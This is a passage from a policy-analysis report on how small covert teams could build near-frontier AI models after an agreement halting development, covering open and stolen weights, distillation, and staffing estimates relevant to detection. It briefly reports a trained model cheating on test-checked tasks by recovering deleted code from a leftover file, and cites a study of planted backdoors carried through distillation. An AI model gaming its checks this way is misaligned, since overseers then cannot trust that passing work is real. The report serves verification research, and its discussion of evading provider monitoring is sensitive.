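A follower also inherits the model's design. It cannot change the number of layers or the tokenizer without losing much of what it downloaded, so it works around the design's limits. Kimi can take in only a limited amount of text at once, for example, so Cursor trained Composer to summarise its own work and continue from the summaries. The choice of optimiser also carries over, as Senghaas and colleagues cite evidence that a model pretrained with Muon does best when it is also post-trained with Muon. Cursor used a different optimiser for Composer 2's extra pretraining and moved to Muon for Composer 2.5.

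The model's knowledge stops at the date of its training text. A search tool can supply some newer information, and Prime Intellect trained its model to use one. For anything the model must know without searching, the team has to continue pretraining on newer text, as Cursor did. That means choosing a data mixture and splitting the model efficiently across the cluster, which is the work that downloading the weights was supposed to avoid.

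### The best open weights on the day of a halt

Suppose an agreement stops AI development, and a covert team has 2,000 H100s and the best open weights published by that day. Nobody releases new weights or recipes afterwards. The team's model is four to eight months behind the frontier, which has stopped advancing, so it counts as near-frontier without further training. It is less clear how much the team can improve it.

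Repeating Prime Intellect's work would take about two weeks on this cluster, or perhaps six for a model like Kimi K2.5, which uses nearly three times as many parameters for each token. Repeating Cursor's work would take about eight months at Olmo 3's efficiency, and probably longer, since reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining. After a halt, the team would have time for a run that long.

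A covert team could keep generating new practice tasks with its open model and very few people. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests. The model being trained must then rebuild the feature, and the tests check the result.

The model also learned to cheat at these tasks. In one case it found a leftover file, worked out its format and recovered part of the code the agent had deleted. Cursor caught this with AI monitoring tools, so a team of three would need similar tools and someone who thought to look for cheating. The method works only where a program can check the answer, which covers much of programming and mathematics but little of the judgement that research or management needs.

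I expect such a team to close most of the gap in programming within a year, much less of the gap in other skills, and none of the gap in knowledge that comes from the closed models' larger pretraining runs. This is a guess based on the results of two companies, both with more people than the covert team would have.

Cursor then began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times the total computation. In July 2026 the two companies released Grok 4.5, which Cursor called the first model it had built for more than software engineering, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Cursor may still have been able to improve on the Kimi base, since it had complained that a shortage of computing was holding it back, but the partnership ended that shortage and gave it a choice that a covert team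 with 2,000 H100s would not have.

The team would depend on a few developers, most of them Chinese, for its starting weights. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives found no American open-weight model competitive on price and performance. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. If those developers stopped publishing a year before a halt, the best weights available to a covert team would be a year older than if they had kept publishing until the halt.

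### Stolen weights

Weights stolen from a closed laboratory would put a team closer to the frontier than any open weights would. While development continues, that advantage lasts only until open models reach the same level, which has recently taken four to eight months. If an agreement halted development, no better open models would appear, so the advantage would last as long as the agreement did. An agreement would therefore make laboratories' existing weights more attractive to steal.

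A stolen model would be harder to build on than an open one. Open weights usually come with a technical report and support in free serving engines. A thief who had only the weights would lack the training code, the data, the documentation and any earlier checkpoints to continue from, and might have to write software for an unfamiliar design before the model ran at a useful speed. These gaps matter much less to someone who only wants to use the model.

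*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) is the standard work on weight theft. It lists 38 kinds of attack and proposes five security levels, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 against a state that makes the theft a top priority.

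Laboratories do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. This is one person's impression. Standards for the top level are still being drafted, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of one, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. If the speaker's estimate still holds, a capable and determined state could probably obtain a closed model's weights.

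Stealing weights saves no more training staff than downloading open ones, because the same post-training jobs remain. It also requires people to plan, approve and carry out the theft. They work for an intelligence service, so they have passed security checks and are used to keeping secrets, and each is probably less likely to talk than a newly hired engineer. Many of them would not need to know what the government did with the weights, but theft still increases the number of people who know something about the project.

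If a laboratory notices that its weights have been stolen, its security staff and its government learn that somebody has them and have every reason to investigate, whereas nobody investigates a download of open weights. Of Scher's three kinds of violator, only a state is likely to have an intelligence service that could steal weights, and a state also has the least need to make do with few engineers.

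## Training on a stronger model's answers

A laboratory that sells access to its models' answers can help a competitor even if it keeps its weights secure. The competitor can collect answers from the stronger model and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. Large laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

### How a student learns from a teacher

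In the full form of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the loss, which in slightly simplified notation is

L = Σₜ D(qₜ ∥ pₜ)

Here qₜ is the teacher's set of probabilities for the token at position t, pₜ is the student's, and D measures how far apart they are. The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

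D(q ∥ p) = Σᵥ q(v) · log(q(v)/p(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only when the two sets match.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2. The student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne. Developers often give the wrong answers more weight by using a temperature, τ, to flatten both the teacher's and the student's probabilities. At τ = 2, the teacher's figures become 69, 21 and 10.

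A team with the teacher's weights can read these probabilities directly. A customer who reaches the model through an API, the interface that lets programs send it requests, normally sees only the text. The team then knows that the teacher wrote "Canberra" but not how likely the alternatives were, so it has to treat the chosen token as certain. With q = 1 for that token and 0 for all others, only one term of the sum is left:

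D = –log p(chosen token)

This is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning. Distilling through an API is therefore the same procedure Arcee used on Trinity's examples, with a stronger model writing the answers. The team collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, throws out poor answers, trains the student on the rest, and tests the result.

The most useful part of a stronger model's output is often the reasoning before the answer, which providers now usually hide. Nathan Lambert thinks that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on (in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

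### Which jobs the teacher takes over

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers without permission. China's government rejects such accusations, but the report is a useful list of the work a strong teacher model can do. Anthropic says Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had Claude write practice tasks with solutions and tests, grade other models' answers, and clean and filter training data. SenseTime reportedly had it write the distillation software and start and monitor training runs. The table compares these uses with what the team would still have to do.

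| Job | What the teacher can do | What the team still does |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Write, clean and grade them | Choose the prompts |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Write tasks, solutions and tests | Check that the tests reward the right behaviour |
| Reinforcement-learning runs | Score some attempts | Generate the attempts and train on them |
| Evaluation | Grade answers | Decide whether a difference between two models is real |

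The first two rows matter most to a small team, because DeepSeek's V4 report does not include its tasks and a team of five could not write enough of its own. Lambert says finding good prompts is now often harder than getting good answers, especially when each prompt needs an environment.

The teacher helps much less with reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the student has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's, and that generating those attempts takes most of the computing. A teacher can grade them, but Lambert doubts that developers use the strongest models for this, because they cost too much and grading by a model is messy.

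In the four-person team, distillation would replace much of person D's writing, but D would still have to run the post-training and the serving software. The team would still need four people, though D's workload would be much more realistic.

### What a million answers cost

Lambert says a fine-tuning set usually has about a million prompts. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, the answers total 10 billion tokens and would cost $250,000 at $25 per million. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), citing Fortune, reports that Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, which would double the total to $500,000. A team that kept only one answer in four would pay $1 million to $2 million for a set of the same size, compared with $20 million for Arcee's whole Trinity project.

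Training on the answers costs very little. Ten billion tokens are about one part in 1,700 of Trinity's pretraining text.

The staff time saved is harder to estimate, because nobody would write a million such answers by hand. At about 8,000 words per answer and one answer a day, the job would take over 4,000 person-years. A team would more realistically write a much smaller set, say 10,000 short answers at two hours each. That is 20,000 hours, or about 11 person-years, so finishing in six months would take 22 people. A teacher model could write 10,000 full-length answers for $2,500. For a secret project, not having 22 more people know about it would be worth far more than the money.

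A team can also run an open-weight teacher on its own chips, but this takes computing time. Lambert says the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data. A million GPU-hours would keep a 2,000-GPU cluster busy for three weeks, which is why he calls distillation through an API a shortcut to more computing.

### How close a student comes

Two studies from early 2025 drew wide attention to distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1 to train six smaller open models. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 73 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 80 per cent for R1 and 47 per cent for the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google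 model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics.

Both results are impressive but narrow. The students had already finished pretraining, and the main gains reported were in mathematics, where a model can improve quickly once it learns to work through a problem at length. These results are not evidence that a student can match its teacher across many kinds of work.

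A student that scores almost as well as its teacher may still behave differently on untested tasks. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which a student's probabilities differed greatly from the teacher's even when the student did well on new examples. Distillation can also change a model's social biases in ways that ordinary test scores don't show.

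*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) measured how much is lost when the student sees only text. The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in a teacher model and measured how strongly it appeared in three students: one with no teacher, one trained on the teacher's text, and one trained with full distillation. In an experiment with Qwen models, the scores were 0.013, 0.398 and 0.513, so text alone passed on

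(0.398 – 0.013)/(0.513 – 0.013) = 77 per cent

of what full distillation did. With Llama models the share was 49 per cent. These are averages of three runs, and the shares in single runs ranged from 66 to 90 per cent for Qwen and from 26 to 61 per cent for Llama. A planted habit isn't the same as skill at mathematics or programming, so the figures show only that text can carry a good part of a teacher's behaviour and that the amount varies.

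Having the teacher's probabilities doesn't always help either. Models from different developers split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) tested methods that get around this. One of them, SimCT, worked when the teacher came from the student's own model family, but with two outside teachers the student began to repeat itself endlessly. Some measures of closeness to the teacher still improved, because repetitive text is easy to predict, so a team watching only those measures would have thought training was going well.

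*In Good GRACEs* (2025) builds on the finding that a stronger model is not always a better teacher, and proposes a score for choosing one. The score closely tracked how well student models did on mathematical reasoning. Lambert reports that the teams behind the main open fine-tuning sets, including Olmo's, have had trouble switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. The strongest closed model may therefore be less useful to a covert project than its test scores suggest.

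### The accusations of 2026

The largest claims about distillation come from a dispute between American and Chinese developers. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee in a letter that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also wrote that Chinese developers were now combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

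Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million more between April and June, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The September report, which covers later months, has much higher figures:

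| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said on 8 September that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports.

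China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and a pretext for industrial monopoly (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*). In July, Beijing had accused American developers of training on Chinese models. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours (NDTV Profit, *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*). After the June accusation, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the Global Times that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic accused SenseTime in September.

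Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they do not measure how much the answers improved the Chinese models. In February, Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thought could meaningfully improve post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has 20 billion. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is 80 times higher, but those exchanges came after it released V4 Pro in April. The exchanges Anthropic has reported therefore explain little of V4 Pro's strength, although DeepSeek may have used other companies' models.

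Many of the exchanges produced no new example answers. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but does not say how many.

Anthropic says distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent work in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. It also has a commercial interest in the dispute and uses distillation to argue for export controls on chips. Lambert, an open-model developer himself, thinks distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He says Fable 5 came out too late for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its answers. Michael Kratsios,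 the White House's science adviser, said in April that distillers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

A direct test would post-train the same base model with and without Claude's answers, but outsiders don't have the data to run it. Lambert's doubts seem well founded for large developers, which have their own data and reinforcement-learning systems, but they apply less to a small team. He says that a developer without a full training pipeline for some skill can gain a great deal by quickly distilling that skill from a leading model, and a team of four would lack a pipeline for most skills.

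### A teacher behind a monitored service

An agreement that stopped development might not stop companies from selling access to their existing models. A covert project could still try to use a closed model as a teacher, but each request would leave a record with the provider. These records can identify people. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched information in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Such records would be better evidence for inspectors than a rumour about a team, because they are dated and show what the team was trying to teach its model.

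A provider first has to notice that its model is being distilled. The February report describes huge volumes of similar requests as a sign of distillation, but the million answers in the cost example are less than 1 per cent of Alibaba's count, and *s1* needed only 1,000. An agreement should therefore not rely on volume alone. Providers can already require customers they find suspicious to prove who they are. An agreement could require all providers to make these checks and set how long they must keep their records.

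Records would still be missing or misleading in several cases. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so the records would have identified those users instead of SenseTime, and inspectors would have needed to find the seller. A project could also train on answers it collected before the agreement without making new requests. If a state breaks the agreement using a model from a company it controls, the records won't help outsiders unless the agreement gives them access.

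A project can avoid providers by using an open-weight teacher. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A project can run an open teacher on its own machines to write tasks and grade answers, which keeps most of the labour saving and leaves no record with a provider. But a team that can download the teacher could also start from its weights, as Cursor did with Kimi. Only a closed teacher is stronger than anything the team could download, by four to eight months of progress on recent measures, and monitoring could catch only distillation from closed teachers.

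## Copying the frontier and moving it

Distillation, downloaded weights and published recipes all depend on someone else having already built a strong model. Building that model is a much larger job. OpenAI's staff compared the two jobs in *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a conversation the company published in April 2025.

### Retraining GPT-4 and building GPT-4.5

Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. OpenAI had credited 287 people for the original model. GPT-4.5 had also taken hundreds of people, according to Deciphr AI's notes and an anonymous summary, *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025).

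The GPT-4.5 project began soon after GPT-4 came out, because OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. According to Deciphr AI, the staff worked for about a year before the training run started. They tested proposed changes at several sizes to check that the benefits held as the model grew, and the model designers and systems engineers spent the last six to nine months fitting the design to the hardware.

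According to extracts on the page *gpt 4.5*, OpenAI could not repeat its earlier approach because no single cluster had enough GPUs. It had to train across several, which the software it had used for GPT-4 could not do. Despite some very large trial runs, the real run started with unresolved problems, and at first the status tracker showed about two years remaining. Engineers sped up the run while it was underway.

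Retraining GPT-4 would repeat hardly any of this work. Paino's five to ten people would have experience training large models, clusters that other staff maintain, and OpenAI's training code, which hundreds of colleagues had improved while building GPT-4.5. An outside team would have to find substitutes for all three. Arcee, the closest real example, needed 20 to 50 people even with free software and rented computers.

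Paino's figure was a spoken estimate, and it probably leaves out post-training because the conversation was about pretraining. GPT-4 was also 25 months old by then, far beyond this report's eight-month limit for near-frontier models.

An outside team would also need a lot of computing power. Repeating GPT-4's training run on 2,000 H100s would take about ten months at Olmo 3's efficiency. Training DeepSeek-V3, which scores higher than GPT-4, would take about a month and a half on the same cluster. Most of that difference comes from methods that other people found or proved after GPT-4.

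### Creating a recipe and following it

Nathan Lambert gives similar figures for post-training in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. He describes how the Allen Institute for AI created Tülu 3, a published post-training recipe with more than 20 authors, between mid-July and 21 November 2024. Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach, and that advancing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

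The Tülu team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, hundreds of them from its own experimental runs. Around 80 per cent of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and finished in less than a day on 8 or 32 H100s. Only a handful used the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and each of those took 256 GPUs for several days.

The team kept 100 to 600 GPUs busy for four to five months, or about 290,000 to 2.2 million GPU-hours. If a run on the largest model took five days, it used about 31,000 GPU-hours. The whole project would then have taken between nine and 70 times as much computing as one final run. Lambert's tenfold ratio is at the low end of that range.

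Lambert's estimate of two to four engineers excludes pretraining because they would start from Llama 3.1, someone else's base model. It also assumes a complete recipe, which DeepSeek's V4 report does not provide.

Neither estimate means that all of the hundreds of people who did the original work were essential. Lambert says the core modelling teams at the most effective laboratories stay small as the companies grow. Only a few people can make the final decisions about architecture and data, but a laboratory can easily add people to collect data or write tests, because they don't need to coordinate closely. A team that copies a published design needs fewer people for both kinds of work, since someone else has already made many of the decisions.

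### Why copying takes less work

A developer looking for a new method has to pay for the ideas that fail as well as the ones that succeed. Suppose a fraction p of new ideas look good in a small trial, and a fraction q of those still work in a large one. If a small trial costs s and a large one costs b, the average cost of finding one idea that works is

C = s/(pq) + b/q

because the developer has to try 1/(pq) ideas in small trials and 1/q in large ones.

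An example with invented success rates shows how much a follower can save. Suppose a small trial takes 10^21 FLOP and a large one takes 10^23 (about 1 per cent of V4 Pro's training). One idea in five passes the small trial, and one in four of those passes the large one. To find one idea that passes both, the developer runs an average of 20 small trials and four large ones, using 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP in all. A follower that reads about the method in the report on a successful large model needs at most one large trial to check it, which saves about three-quarters of the computing. The follower saves a larger share of the labour, because it has to program one idea instead of 20.

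A new frontier model also needs many such ideas. One speaker in the OpenAI conversation expected progress to come from combining gains in data efficiency of 10 or 20 per cent each. If these gains multiplied fully, a tenfold improvement would take 13 to 25 of them. At 20 small trials per success, that is 260 to 500 trials, which helps explain why the work occupies hundreds of people.

The true number is probably higher, because improvements overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of changes on small models. Multiplying the gains from each change gave an expected 21.7-fold saving in compute, but together the changes saved only 7.9-fold. Somebody therefore has to test the combination as well as the parts, but a follower who copies a whole design gets a combination that already works.

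Knowing that something is possible helps other laboratories do it even when nobody has published the method, because they stop wondering whether it can be done and put effort into doing it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months. DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

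### Do new ideas need a large cluster?

The cost of research also depends on how many GPUs it takes to test an idea, and two studies seem to disagree about this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which is the count Scher cites.

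The table converts some of his figures into time on a single H100 at peak speed and gives the size of the machine the original researchers used.

| Innovation | What it does | Time on one H100 | Original hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Cuts text into tokens | 2.5 hours | 0.02 |
| Transformer | The basic design of today's language models | 11 hours | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the model at a steady size | 38 hours | 0.15 |
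| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster, with the same result | 7 days | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's memory needs over many GPUs | Almost none | 50 |

ZeRO is one of nine innovations that used hardly any computation. Its inventors didn't need to train a whole model, because the method leaves the mathematics unchanged, but they needed many GPUs to check that it worked. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone would be unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of new algorithms.

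Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To account for that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed recent innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Together, the changes they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. From the literature, they estimated that other innovations, such as mixture-of-experts designs, added a further gain of less than 10 times. Most of the 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained.

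They found that much of the rest came from improvements whose gains grow with the size of the training run. The Transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77 times. At 2023 budgets, the switch to Transformers gave a gain of 352 times, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text gave another 3.7 times. Those two changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply.

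The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's 32 billion, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation.

The Transformer shows how both studies can be right. Its inventors used as much computing as one H100 provides in half a day, so it counts in Barnett's list as a discovery that took little computing. It was also the most valuable change that Gundlach and colleagues examined. Its value kept growing as developers trained larger models, so only people with far more computing than its inventors used could learn how much it was worth. Barnett also gives all 36 innovations equal weight, although a few may have mattered more than all the others together.

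Barnett mostly measured s, the computing needed for the small trial. He says that his figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of confirming an idea at scale, which p, q and b describe. Scher cites a 2025 interview with Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer to make the point that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. With the invented numbers above, the small trials take only 5 per cent of the total computing, so most innovations could start on eight GPUs while most of the research computing still went to large tests.

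The two studies conflict about what would happen if researchers lost access to large clusters. Barnett counts the ideas that someone could still have tried. Gundlach and colleagues imply that the gains would be much smaller, because many improvements pay off only in larger runs. Those gains would total less than 100-fold over 11 years, or at most 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year for the full 22,000-fold gain in Ho and colleagues. Barnett also finds that the computation used to develop new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

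A covert project with 2,000 GPUs could still run tests of that size, though each would take up half its cluster. Its main advantage over an original researcher is that other developers have already run many of the large tests. When DeepSeek publishes a 671-billion-parameter model with a new component, readers learn how to build the component and that it worked at that size. Arcee chose the Muon optimiser based on this kind of evidence.

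### The final run and the research before it

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run is a reasonable guide to what a follower would pay to repeat it, if the recipe were complete and nothing went wrong. The figure is of little use for estimating what V3 cost to develop.

Salaries alone would have exceeded the published figure. Epoch AI puts a junior DeepSeek researcher's pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At those rates, six months' pay for the roughly 150 technical staff on the V3 author list would come to $7.5 million to $15 million. No public source gives the cost of the failed and preliminary experiments.

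Figures for other developers suggest that experiments usually account for most of the computing bill. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), AI laboratories often give a large part of their compute to experiments. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Both companies are behind the American leaders, so following does not by itself remove the cost of research. As the frontier moves, they have to find out which of the leaders' methods work for them and develop some of their own.

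Arcee did little research of its own, and its model trailed the frontier by much more than Z.ai's did. Skipping research can save a follower a lot, but it may also be partly why the follower ends up further behind. Arcee also had less money and computing power, so the comparison doesn't show how much the research mattered.

### Can a follower take the lead?

If moving the frontier requires large experiments, and followers get by because they skip them, it seems a follower could never lead. Epoch AI makes a careful version of this argument about developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Richer laboratories can test more ideas and gain more from improvements whose benefits grow with scale. They can also outbid others for staff. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000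 a year.

Copying does not close the gap either, because the leaders can read the followers' papers too. A follower that understood a new method the day a leader released it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working. Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier.

DeepSeek is the strongest example of a follower that went on to introduce methods others adopted. These include GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and MLA, a form of attention that uses less memory. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, five were DeepSeek's own, though he warns that developers tend to cite themselves. Moonshot AI, another follower, contributed QK-Clip. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of computing may even encourage such innovation, because a risky experiment uses fewer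 resources when the training run is small.

So followers can invent new methods without leading. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was still eight months behind the frontier when it came out. OpenAI and Google can apply DeepSeek's published methods on larger clusters, so its inventions advance the frontier as well as its own models. A covert project would not help its competitors this way, because it would keep reading other people's work while publishing nothing.

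The argument against followers also depends on the leaders continuing to improve their models. If an agreement stopped them, a covert project that had matched the best existing model would take the lead with any further improvement. It could try the same recipe with more compute, since developers can predict quite well how training error falls as runs get larger. It could also look for small improvements, many of which it could first test on a few GPUs.

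That last step would still be harder than all the copying before it. The team would have no equivalent of the Olmo logs or Hugging Face's account, which show what scores to expect and which faults to look for when training smaller models. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 suggests how much can go wrong, although that was an attempt at a tenfold jump, and a project could aim for much less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) called the model the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", but the page *gpt 4.5* argues that it never justified its running cost, at $75 per million input tokens against $5 for GPT-4o.

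Lambert says a smaller niche needs a smaller team. A covert group that could not advance general capability might therefore still pass the old frontier in one area, most likely one like programming, where a computer can check the answers. Cursor came close to the leaders in programming with 54 credited people and a base model it had not trained. No known team of five to ten people has passed the leaders in any broad area.

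### If the leaders stop publishing

Followers would lose some of their advantage if the leaders published less. But the companies with the best models already keep most of their methods private, and others have still caught up. Other labs reproduced o1's main ability within months, although OpenAI had not explained how to build it. Epoch AI notes that ideas also spread when researchers talk to each other or change employers.

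The most useful recipes come from developers who are behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the Allen Institute. A small team would lose more if they stopped publishing than if OpenAI became more secretive. These developers could quickly change their minds about publishing. Epoch AI describes how Meta moved away from open models after its chief executive had publicly argued for them, while Baidu, previously committed to closed models, released open weights after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

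The leaders could also keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers. Followers could then no longer distill from those models, and they might not learn that a new ability was possible. They would have to explore more of the dead ends themselves. The gap could widen further if the leaders used their private models to speed up their own research.

The effect on a small team would depend on its target. A team trying to match DeepSeek V4 Pro would lose nothing, because the weights and the report are already public. A team trying to stay within eight months of an advancing frontier would find it harder with each new generation. If the leaders withheld their best models, the measured frontier would advance more slowly, and a follower could appear to be catching up in tests while falling further behind.

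## How few people, and what that means for detection

How many people a covert project needs depends on what it is trying to build and where it starts. Nobody has published a headcount for such a project, so the figures below are this report's own estimates, based on the worked examples and the sizes of real teams. They include training staff at partner firms as well as at the developer. They are for a team working after an agreement has stopped the frontier from advancing, so it can take a year or more. The team is also assumed to have about 2,000 H100s, free software, open-weight agents on its own machines and at least one member who has led a large run.

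### Estimates for each route

The low estimate assumes that one person does both jobs in any pair that someone has combined on a real project. That leaves four people to pretrain a model from scratch, or three to post-train someone else's base model. One more person covers for illness.

The middle estimate includes a specialist for each job, one or two engineers to share the night call-outs, and some people for data and practice tasks, where software and agents save the least work. For pretraining from scratch, it includes ten people for data and practice tasks. Going by OpenAI's staff survey, six people with agents can do about as much as ten without, so these ten would do the work of about 17. K2-V2 had 12 people on pretraining data and 11 on the later stages, so between 12 and 23 in all, depending on how many did both.

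| Middle estimate | From scratch | Post-training open weights | The same, with a teacher model writing the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist per job | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Night and absence cover | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Data and practice tasks | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | **8** |

A team starting from stolen weights needs about two more people than one starting from open weights, because someone has to write software for an undocumented design. The middle estimate for advancing the frontier assumes, following Nathan Lambert, that this takes about ten times the resources of repeating documented work. Scaling up a team of 20 gives 200 people, close to the roughly 210 technical staff on DeepSeek's V3.2 list.

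The high estimates are based on the sizes of real teams. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts 168 authors for Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series as the near-frontier Kimi K2.6, and 470 contributors for GPT-5. The other high estimates come from the teams at Cursor (54 people) and Prime Intellect (22 people). No team is known to have trained further on stolen weights, so the high estimate for that approach is Cursor's team size plus a few people.

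| Route | Low | Middle | High | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | 5 | 20 | 170 | Experience |
| Training further on open weights | 4 | 12 | 55 | Cluster size |
| Training further on stolen weights | 5 | 14 | 60 | Experience |
| Distillation into an open base model | 4 | 8 | 22 | Access to a teacher model |
| Moving beyond the frontier | 30 | 200 | 470 | Cluster size |

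The middle figure for pretraining from scratch is the most likely to be wrong. The survey's rate would reduce Trinity's team of a little over 30 to about 20, but Trinity was at least 13 months behind the frontier. The estimate therefore assumes that Arcee was held back more by a lack of money and chips than by a lack of people. If it was mainly short of people, the true figure is closer to 170.

Experience matters most when the team has no published record to check its work against. Five people who had all trained large models might manage a run like DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but five newcomers probably could not.

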